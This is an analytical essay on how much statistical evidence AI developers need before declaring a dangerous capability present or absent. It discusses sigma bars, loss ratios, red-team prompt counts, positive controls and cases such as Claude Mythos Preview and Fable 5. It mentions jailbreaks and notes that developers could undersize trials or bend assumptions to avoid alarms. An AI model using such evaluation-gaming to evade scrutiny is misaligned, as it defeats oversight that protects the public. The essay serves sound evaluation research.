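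Reporting probabilities is also difficult because, as Staley notes, scientists have no agreed way to choose the prior. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own prior odds. That would work well for the simple trial above. But METR's assessment of Anthropic's research drew on interviews and redacted records, so readers would have no way to separate the evidence from the evaluators' judgment.

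The division of labour would still be better than having one group judge both the evidence and the harm from errors. An AI company loses sales and research time to a false alarm, while most of the harm from a miss falls on people outside the company. Executives who count only the company's losses will use a lower loss ratio than the public would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a related point about deciding which companies need audits, which is that some people will be more willing to tolerate needless audits and others to tolerate dangerous systems that escape scrutiny.

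### Two proposals for AI tests

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers who run uplift trials should "invert the usual priorities" of behavioural science, because missing a model that makes a catastrophe possible is worse than a false alarm. Behavioural scientists commonly accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of a miss. At even prior odds, that design is best if a false alarm is about 2.7 times as bad as a miss. The proposal to require 95 percent power at the 5 percent level would lower the chance of a miss to 5 percent, the same as the chance of a false alarm.

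This treats the two errors equally, so it is not a full inversion. The cut-off of 1.6 sigma is halfway between the results expected from a harmless model and a dangerous one. It is the best cut-off if the two errors are equally bad and the prior odds of danger are even, or if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the prior odds of danger are 1 to 100. If a miss is 100 times as bad and the odds are even, a trial of the proposed size should use a cut-off of about 0.2 sigma.

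The choice of the smallest effect worth detecting matters even more than the error rates. A trial needs about 134 people in each group to detect a rise from 10 to 25 percent with 95 percent power, but only about 23 to detect a fivefold rise, the example that Vaccaro and colleagues give. The smaller trial would detect the rise to 25 percent only about 39 percent of the time. A developer that picks a fivefold rise has decided that missing smaller ones is acceptable, which is as much a judgment about costs as the choice of significance level.

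Vaccaro and colleagues also want lenient corrections when researchers test many hypotheses at once. The strict Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. If the imagined trial were one of ten, the correction would raise its bar from 1.6 to 2.6 sigma and cut its chance of detecting the capability from 80 to 47 percent. They recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

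In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs applies the expected-cost rule to a developer that wants to release a model after a test with no harmful answers. Her evidence threshold is

$$\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

The developer may release the model only if the likelihood ratio is at or below $\tau$, the same threshold above which the evidence justifies declaring the danger present. If a miss is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the prior odds are even, $\tau$ is 0.01. To justify release, a clean result must then be at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one.

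How many prompts this takes depends on how often a dangerous model would give a harmful answer. Kaur compares each unacceptable rate with a rate half as high. Testers need 915 prompts without a harmful answer if the unacceptable rate is 1 percent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 percent, and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent. They could meet the same standard with far fewer attempts if the test separated dangerous models from acceptable ones more sharply. Suppose a skilled team trying to provoke harmful answers would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. Three independent failures by such teams would then be enough.

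The threshold $\tau$ also depends heavily on the prior odds. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, with the same costs, $\tau$ rises to 10. Before any testing the likelihood ratio is 1, which is below that threshold, so the developer could release the model untested. Kaur asks evaluators to publish the loss ratio and prior odds behind their threshold, which would at least let outsiders see when an optimistic assumption had replaced a test.

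### What would a miss cost?

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put a figure on the harm a model could add. For each kind of attack, they calculate

$$\text{expected harm}=N\times P_{\text{success}}\times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P_{\text{success}}$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the harm from each success. They add up the extra harm across ten kinds of cyberattack, starting from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year.

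In one analysis, the central estimate is that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime if anyone could pay to use it over the internet, and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers could use it. The figure for public access could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion because the existing cost of cybercrime is so uncertain.

Most of that harm depends little on the advanced capability that a threshold is meant to catch. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues still estimate $49.9 billion of extra harm from a model that never completed it, nearly all of it from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware attacks on small businesses. Only about $18 billion depends on the ability that the simulated attack measures, so this is the better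 figure for the cost of missing that ability.

Suppose a cyber test were as sensitive as the uplift trial with 77 people in each group, and the prior odds were even. For 5 sigma to be the best bar, a false alarm would have to cost 11,800 times $18 billion, or about $212 trillion a year, which is more than the world produces. Even at the low end of the range, it would have to cost about $42 trillion.

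These figures are good enough to reject an extreme bar, but not to choose a precise one. Anterola and colleagues supplied most of the inputs from their own judgment, including how much vetting customers would reduce the harm, and they left out the help AI gives to defenders. A loss ratio of 100 would imply that a false alarm, which means restricting a harmless model, costs about $180 million a year, but they did not estimate that cost.

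Their proposed trigger for stronger cyber safeguards is a success rate distinguishable from zero on the simulated attack, regardless of the dollar figures. A developer would run a fixed number of attempts with a fixed computing budget, and one success would be enough under the proposed statistical test. This is a low bar in one sense, but a model that can't complete the attack will never succeed, so one genuine success proves that the model has some ability.

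They give no dollar or casualty figure for biological weapons, where the stakes may be highest. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how many people attempt them, how often they succeed, or how many people each one would kill. Experts can estimate these numbers, but they have no past attacks to check them against.

### When nobody agrees on the numbers

Developers, regulators and the public will disagree about the loss ratio and the prior odds. The table shows how much these disagreements change the best cut-off in the trial with 77 people in each group.

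| Relative cost of the errors | Even prior odds | Prior odds of 1 to 10 | Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm 100 times as costly | 3.1 sigma | 4.0 sigma | 5.9 sigma |
| Equal | 1.3 sigma | 2.2 sigma | 4.0 sigma |
| Miss 100 times as costly | −0.6 sigma | 0.3 sigma | 2.2 sigma |
| Miss 10,000 times as costly | −2.4 sigma | −1.5 sigma | 0.3 sigma |
| Miss 1 million times as costly | −4.3 sigma | −3.4 sigma | −1.5 sigma |

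A tenfold change in either the prior odds or the ratio of harm between a miss and a false alarm moves the cut-off by only 0.9 sigma, so people can disagree a good deal about both and still agree that 5 sigma is too high. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the prior odds would have to be below about 1 in 1.2 million to justify a 5-sigma standard.

The bottom row shows the opposite problem. Someone might value the damage from a pandemic at $10 trillion and the cost of a false alarm at $10 million, and conclude that the loss ratio is a million. At even prior odds, the developer would then declare a dangerous capability unless the result was below −4.3 sigma. A useless model would score that low only about once in 100,000 trials. Even at prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the developer would declare 93 percent of useless models dangerous. With a large enough loss ratio, the developer would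 declare virtually every model dangerous, and the test result would have almost no effect on the decision.

Treating a miss as if it were a pandemic overstates its expected cost, because most people with access to a dangerous model won't try to build a weapon, and most who try will fail. If a miss raises the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 1 in 10,000, its expected cost is $1 billion and the loss ratio is 100. At 1 in 100 the ratio is 10,000, and at 1 in a million it is 1. Nobody has the data to determine which figure is right. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates for rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range instead of a clear line. It advises developers to leave safety margins and err on the side of safety.

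A developer could also exploit uncertainty about the loss ratio and the prior odds. Dividing each by 100 would raise the best cut-off from −0.6 to 3.1 sigma without any change in the evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that companies may be tempted to produce artificially low risk estimates when limits depend on them, and recommends using such estimates to help set capability thresholds but not to determine them. The expected-cost rule needs similar caution because it can't ensure that a developer chooses its inputs honestly, though it can show what someone would have to believe to defend a particular bar.

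It can be reasonable to take a precaution with every model. Anthropic's level 2 protections covered every Claude model before Opus 4, whether or not anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. A developer doesn't need a test to justify a safeguard that imposes little burden. Tests matter for more burdensome safeguards, where a plausible result could change the decision.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on which safeguard the declaration triggers, so one capability may need several bars. Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as adding filters unnecessarily and the same as halting development unnecessarily, and either safeguard would prevent the same harm. At even prior odds, the developer should add the filters if the result is above −0.6 sigma and halt development only if it is above 1.25 sigma.

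## What is the best case for a demanding bar?

On the assumptions above, a 1.25-sigma result could justify halting development, but it would not persuade anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. A developer can't keep up expensive precautions for long without the support of its investors and customers, and a government should hesitate to restrict people because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. Supporters of a demanding bar can also point to the many tests developers run, the harm false alarms do, and the commercial pressure on companies to bend their own rules.

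### Evidence that convinces sceptics

Sceptics can find grounds to object to most tests of dangerous capabilities. In 2024, leading models did about as well on difficult biology questions as PhD students who had an hour per question and could search online. But a model can know a lot of biology without being able to guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure, and models were much worse than PhD-level researchers at working out why an experiment had failed.

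A model that fails an easy test is probably safe. Because a model can pass one without being dangerous, developers keep replacing their tests with harder ones. They could run out of harder tests before sceptics accept that any model is dangerous enough to justify costly measures.

One remedy is to agree in advance on a trial that would settle the argument. Half of a large group of untrained people would have an AI mentor, and the other half would have only the internet. Each person would get $50,000 and three months in a secure laboratory equipped like a garage workshop. They would have to find a method, buy the equipment and make a relatively harmless virus without expert help.

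Such a trial would be more convincing because it is more realistic, and realism has little to do with sigma level. If people succeeded in an easier trial, sceptics could accept that the result wasn't due to chance and still object that smallpox is much harder to make than the virus in the trial, that terrorists don't have professional laboratories, or that making a virus is only one part of an attack. The trial by Zhang and colleagues reached about 5.8 sigma, but all of these objections apply to it because its novices solved problems at a computer.

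Meeting a high bar would also take money that could be spent on making the evidence more realistic. Suppose 2 percent of participants would succeed without the model and 10 percent with it. To have 80 percent power, the trial would need roughly 106 people in each group at the 5 percent level, and 585 at 5 sigma. The participants' allowances alone would cost about $11 million for the smaller trial and $59 million for the larger. With the extra $48 million, the organisers could repeat the smaller trial with other viruses and other kinds of participants, which would address objections that a higher sigma level can't.

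A dispute in June 2026 shows that statistical certainty can matter very little. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models* that the government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards, because it let people use the models to look for software weaknesses. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too.

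*US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Moon, 2026) reports that access returned on 1 July. The two sides had disagreed about how much harm the jailbreak could add, and repeating it any number of times would not have settled that question. There is a good case for requiring strong evidence before a step as drastic as withdrawing access, but the missing evidence here was about the size of the danger.

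### Two hundred tests and ten false alarms

AI developers, like physicists, look for signals in many places, so they also face the look-elsewhere effect. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on each of ten checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. If the model has none of the capabilities and the 200 tests are independent, a 5 percent bar will produce about 10 false alarms on average, and almost always at least one. At 5 sigma, the developer could expect one false alarm in about 17,000 rounds of 200 tests.

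The developer clearly has to allow for the number of tests, but it doesn't need 5 sigma to do so. For 200 tests, the Bonferroni correction gives a bar of about 3.5 sigma. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The developer chooses $q$, the largest share of its alarms that it is willing to see turn out false on average, and ranks its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the highest rank $i$ for which

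$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and declares every capability up to that rank. Grosso and colleagues note that particle physicists have seldom adopted this method.

A third option is to keep the 5 percent bar and repeat every test that passes, using new data. The table compares these rules for 200 independent tests, 20 of which test for a capability the model has. Each test is as sensitive as the earlier trial with 77 people in each group, and $q$ is 10 percent.

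| Rule | Approximate bar | False alarms from the other 180 tests | Real capabilities found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, no correction | 1.6 sigma | 9 | 16 |
| 5 percent, then repeat the tests that pass | 1.6 sigma, twice | 0.5 | 13 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.6 sigma | 1 | 9 or 10 |
| Bonferroni | 3.5 sigma | 0.05 | 3 |
| 5 sigma | 5 sigma | Almost none | 0.1 |

Repeating the tests that pass would require only about 25 extra tests and would eliminate nearly all the false alarms while still finding most of the real capabilities. The repeats might take a day if the tests are automated, but laboratory trials would take months, and the developer would have to decide what precautions to take in the meantime.

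Tests of the same model are also not independent. Successive checkpoints are nearly the same model, and several tests may use the same volunteers or similar questions. In the extreme case where the 20 tests of each checkpoint always pass or fail together, the average number of false alarms at the 5 percent level is still 10, but they come in batches of 20, and about 60 percent of the time there are none. The developer has in effect run ten tests, one per checkpoint, and a Bonferroni correction for ten tests requires only 2.6 sigma. This is why Grosso and colleagues call the usual correction "needlessly conservative for correlated tests". A variant of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works however the tests are related, though it finds fewer real capabilities.

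Several modest results can also add up to strong evidence. If five tests have independent errors and each reaches 2.5 sigma, their combined result is about 5.6 sigma, but a developer that applied a 5-sigma bar to each test separately would dismiss all five.

### What false alarms have cost

Safeguards can inconvenience many legitimate users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Some users had their work interrupted when harmless requests triggered the filters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic rewrote the filters' rules in August, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent. By the standards of the new rules, most of the earlier diversions were unnecessary.

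That figure shows how much an overly broad safeguard can burden students, patients and researchers, though it isn't a false-positive rate, which would be the share of all harmless questions that the filters blocked. It doesn't show that Anthropic declared the capability too readily, because Anthropic had found in tests that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Anthropic fixed the problem by targeting the filters more precisely. Demanding 5-sigma evidence before using any filters would have spared legitimate users the inconvenience, but it would also have left dangerous requests unfiltered.

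False alarms can also delay benefits, including safety benefits. The June shutdown took Fable 5 away from people who were using it to find and repair software weaknesses. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the same tools can help both attackers and defenders. A mistaken restriction on a cyber model may therefore leave the public less safe, which should count as a harm of false alarms along with lost sales.

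A cautious company may also fall behind less careful rivals, which may then set the industry's standards. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on their own. But a delay doesn't always cause a company to fall behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Anthropic still became one of the leading developers. That is only one example, however, and we would be less likely to hear about a similar delay from a company that lost its position because of it.

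Developers that respond to a false alarm by restricting only one product or adding filters risk less of this damage than those that stop research. The damage also depends on whether rivals face the same rule, which is why the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole industry.

The last risk of a false alarm is that people may stop listening to warnings. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) says that some people who warned about AI in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and that a backlash was clearly inevitable. This is a plausible account of how warnings lose their force, but it is one executive's impression, and he doesn't measure the effect. It also concerns people who claimed more than they could support, and a developer can take precautions without overclaiming. Anthropic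 added protections to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure the model needed them, and used the time to test and refine them. It would have had no claim to retract if the model had proved harmless.

A missed danger can damage trust as well. If someone used a model in a serious attack after its developer had declared it harmless, few people would believe the developer's next reassurance.

### A number that is hard to bend

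A company that decides case by case how much evidence is enough can raise its standard whenever an alarm would be inconvenient. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" on safety. A numerical standard published in advance would be harder to adjust after a disappointing result. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) in September, when he welcomed some temporary slowdowns but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

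This is a good reason to publish a number in advance, but not to choose 5 sigma, because a company can commit to 2 sigma just as firmly. If the evidence must reach that number before a company declares a capability present, a high number also favours the company, because the declaration usually loses it money.

Under a 5-sigma rule, the company could avoid most alarms by running small trials. Cutting the earlier trial from 77 people in each group to 20 would reduce the chance of detecting the dangerous model from 0.6 percent to about 0.01 percent. The company would save money and follow its published rule exactly, but would almost never have to declare that a model had crossed the threshold. A fixed bar would make dishonesty harder only if the company also had to fix the size and sensitivity of its trials in advance.

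### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for a general release. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations, many of them large technology companies, so they could secure their software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits under a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the policy research group IAPS urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk.

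Others suspected that the claims were exaggerated. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who thought them "overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had made a video about the danger within days of the announcement. After hearing the criticism, he put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50" (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

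The early independent tests did not settle the question. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, described the model as "a step up over previous frontier models". But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In one simulated attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model the institute tested failed all ten. If Mythos Preview and one of those models were equally capable, three successes in their twenty combined attempts would all come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten, so the result doesn't meet even a 5 percent bar for showing that Mythos Preview is better.

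By June, there was much more evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

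The lower end of Epoch AI's interval is four months below its estimate. If the uncertainty on that side follows a bell curve, one sigma is about 2.4 months, so the estimate is about 2.9 sigma above no jump. Physicists would hesitate to call that even "evidence". Some of the most useful benchmarks also came out after the April announcement. If Anthropic had needed 5-sigma evidence of a jump before restricting Mythos Preview, it could have released the model to everyone in April and would still have had no grounds to restrict it in June.

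The sceptics had a stronger case on finding unknown weaknesses, which is a separate skill. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious weaknesses discovered was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Chance can hardly explain an increase that large, but Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program whose developers had reportedly already checked it with several other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

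Anthropic's April claims were partly right, and the rest remain uncertain. Its restriction was still reasonable, because the model really could exploit weaknesses and the restriction let many defenders use it first. The restriction mainly harmed defenders outside the programme, who could not use the model or check Anthropic's claims. Sceptics were right to ask for better evidence, but outside researchers could supply it while the restriction was in place.

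### A delay without an alarm

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

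Outside forecasters expect the delay to have a much smaller effect on the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic is still doing research during the delay, so it can make up most of the lost time later. The two figures are compatible, because launching a product six weeks late may hurt a company badly but hardly slow the field as a whole.

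If Lifland is right, even an unnecessary delay of this kind would postpone the benefits of AI by only a few days. It wouldn't give society much more time either, so the delay's value depends mostly on whether Anthropic improves its security and alignment during those weeks. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, although many things can move a share price in a day.

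No test result triggered the delay, so a 5-sigma rule would not have applied. The delay is an example of the discretion that worries Adler, because Anthropic chose when to stop and will choose when to resume. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much it gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had finished the first stage of training some other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

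A company can make its delays predictable without setting a sigma level. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They use the same forecasting model as Lifland, so their figures are not an independent check on his. Amodei's waiting period would not require proof that the new model was dangerous, but someone would still have to decide whether it was "significantly" more capable.

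## What would it take to declare a capability absent?

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The null hypothesis is then that the model has the capability at a dangerous level, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject it.

Failing to detect a capability isn't enough to declare it absent, and a higher bar for detection makes that failure weaker evidence of absence. In the trial with 77 people in each group, a useless model almost never reaches 5 sigma, but a model that raises the success rate from 10 to 25 percent also falls short 99.4 percent of the time. Since both models almost always fall short, that result should hardly change anyone's opinion of whether a model is dangerous. At a 5 percent significance level, the useless model falls short 95 percent of the time and the dangerous one only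 20 percent, so falling short cuts the odds that a model is dangerous almost fivefold.

### Choosing a limit in advance

An equivalence test is designed to show that an effect is small. The developer first chooses a margin, $\Delta$, the smallest effect it would consider dangerous. It then tests two null hypotheses: that the true effect is at least $\Delta$, and that it is at most $-\Delta$. If it can reject both, the effect is too small to matter in either direction. For a dangerous capability only the upper limit matters, because a model that makes novices worse at biology isn't a threat. The developer can clear the model if

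$$\hat d+z_\alpha\,\text{SE}<\Delta$$

where $\hat d$ is the measured difference between the groups, SE is the usual size of chance variation in that difference, and $z_\alpha$ is the bar in sigmas. If 20 people out of 100 succeed in each group, $\hat d$ is zero and SE is about 5.7 percentage points. The developer can rule out a rise of more than 9 points at 95 percent confidence, but at 5 sigma it can rule out only a rise of more than 28 points.

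An effect can be statistically significant and still be negligible. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined whether scaffolds, the software that helps a model plan and carry out its work, change its scores on safety benchmarks. It used an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, the smallest difference that might plausibly affect a decision to release a model. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons showed equivalence. One scaffold had a statistically significant effect overall (p = 0.017), but the effect was within the margin.

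Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends basing it on a practical requirement instead of a round number. Researchers who never set a margin can still work out which effects their data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such limits "exclusion bounds" and distinguishes them from a finding of equivalence, because they come from the data rather than from a prior decision about the smallest effect that matters.

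### What a clean record rules out

In many tests of AI models, testers simply count how often the model succeeds at something dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed in a proportion $p$ of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out $p$ with a risk of error of $\alpha$, testers need this probability to be no more than $\alpha$, so

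$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{-\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

The approximation works because $-\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $p$ when $p$ is small. At 95 percent confidence, $\ln 20$ is about 3, so testers need about $3/p$ attempts without a success. At 5 sigma, the logarithm of 3.5 million is about 15, so they need about $15/p$. For a 1 percent rate, these formulas give approximately the 299 and 1,499 attempts.

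Medical researchers call the 95 percent version the rule of three, and use it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no side effects doesn't show a treatment has none, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes a more general formula that works for other confidence levels, including the one a 5-sigma rule would require.

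Meeting a 5-sigma bar for absence takes about five times as many attempts as meeting a 95 percent bar, whatever the value of $p$. If testers again run 100 two-hour attempts at a time, they can finish the 299 attempts for 95 percent in 6 hours and the 1,499 for 5 sigma in 30, so 5 sigma is practical for automated tests like this.

A longer test also gives an acceptable model more chances to fail. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a tenth of the dangerous rate, has a 74 percent chance of no successes in 299 attempts, but only a 22 percent chance of none in 1,499. Testers can avoid this by allowing a few successes in a larger test. Four or fewer successes in 2,500 attempts also rule out a 1 percent rate at 5 sigma, and the acceptable model would pass about 89 percent of the time. Testers have to fix the number of attempts and the number of allowed successes beforehand, or they could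 keep testing until the model passed.

### Rates that no benchmark can rule out

For very rare harms, even automated tests become too large to run. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur calculates where this happens. She compares a model that has an unacceptable harm rate with one whose rate is a fraction $r$ of that, and asks how much a clean record should reduce the odds that the tested model is the unacceptable one. If testers can run at most $N_{\max}$ independent prompts and want to multiply those odds by $\tau$ or less, the lowest harm rate they can test for is

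$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

With a limit of 100,000 prompts and $r$ equal to one half, a clean record can halve the odds of danger only if the unacceptable rate is above about 1 in 72,000. A hundredfold reduction requires a rate above about 1 in 11,000. Kaur argues that when the rate is below the boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

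The table shows how many prompts each claim requires, with no harmful answer to any of them. The first four rows are from Kaur's "claims ladder", and the last row applies the formula for a clean record at 5 sigma.

| What a clean record would do | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Rule out the rate at 95 percent | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
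| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Rule out the rate at 5 sigma | 1,499 | 15,058 | 150,643 | about 1.5 million |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If a model gave no harmful answers on it, the result would rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 at 5 sigma, but not 1 in 1,000 even at 95 percent confidence. The widely used AdvBench has 520 prompts, so the same result there would rule out rates above 1 in 174 at 95 percent or 1 in 35 at 5 sigma. Kaur wants developers to publish a limit like this instead of just reporting that they saw no harmful answers.

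Even these figures assume that every prompt is an independent test. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in families of $m$ and the correlation within a family is $\rho$, the number of independent prompts is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 1,499 prompts give about as much information as 441 independent ones. That is enough to rule out a 1 percent rate at 95 percent confidence, but not at 5 sigma.

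### Could the test have found the capability?

Negative test results are evidence that a capability is absent only if the test would have found it in a model that had it. Kaur therefore asks developers to run their test on a positive control, a model already known to have the capability, and measure how often the test detects that capability. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

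Let $q_1$ be the probability that one round of testing draws out the harmful behaviour from a dangerous model, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. After $n$ independent rounds without a success, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

This is the physicists' $CL_s$ applied to a result of zero. Under this rule, developers can't clear a model with a test that couldn't have detected the danger. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are equal, the ratio stays at 1 no matter how long they test.

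A team of skilled testers may therefore have a high success rate and still provide little evidence. Suppose the team succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of acceptable ones. Five failed rounds would reduce the odds that a model is dangerous only about 7.6-fold. If the team succeeded against just 10 percent of acceptable models, a single failed round would reduce those odds ninefold. Testers also have to count only independent rounds. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each in response to the last answer, has run one independent round.

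If the team would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models, seven failed rounds would rule out danger at 5 sigma. But the team has to estimate that rate from the positive control. If it succeeded in nine of ten rounds against the control, the true rate could be as low as 61 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the team would need 17 failed rounds. Even then, the overall conclusion wouldn't reach 5 sigma, because it would rest on an estimate with only 95 percent confidence.

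*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper limits on capabilities. That is right in the sense that finding no dangerous capability shows only what particular testers could get from the model with particular tools, and someone else might get more. A positive control partly addresses this objection by showing that the method detects the capability in at least one model that has it, although the same method can still understate what a different model can do.

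### Many attempts and many steps

An attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the success rate has to be below about 1 in 10,000. Showing that it is takes about 30,000 test attempts with no successes at 95 percent confidence, or 150,000 at 5 sigma. Before choosing which success rate to rule out, a developer therefore has to consider how many attempts people will make.

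Dangerous tasks often have several steps, and testers may check separately whether a model can complete each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a record with no successes means then depends on what happens after a failure. For example, a model might face a four-step task with a 1 percent chance of success each time it tries a step. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing the task within 20 such tries is about 1 in 6 million. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

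They apply this to a record of 40 failures, ten at each of four steps. At 97.5 percent confidence, the model's chance of completing the task is at most 1 percent over as many as 169 tries if each failure erases all progress. If the model keeps its progress, that limit holds for only 10 tries. Both figures assume, though the test can't check it, that a model in real use is no more likely to succeed at any step than it was in the test, even after learning from earlier tries.

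### Weak negative findings and shorter tests

Developers may already be claiming more than their negative results support. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applied statistical tests of absence to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results came from evaluations too small to support the policy claims made alongside them.

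Anthropic's RNA design test gave each model eight attempts. If a model failed all eight, Anthropic could use the formula for a clean record to rule out a success rate above 31 percent at 95 percent confidence, but only rates above 85 percent at 5 sigma.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose shortening larger tests by making them sequential. Testers update the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stop as soon as it reaches a limit they set in advance. The guarantees stay the same, but when the capability is truly absent, the test needs up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average.

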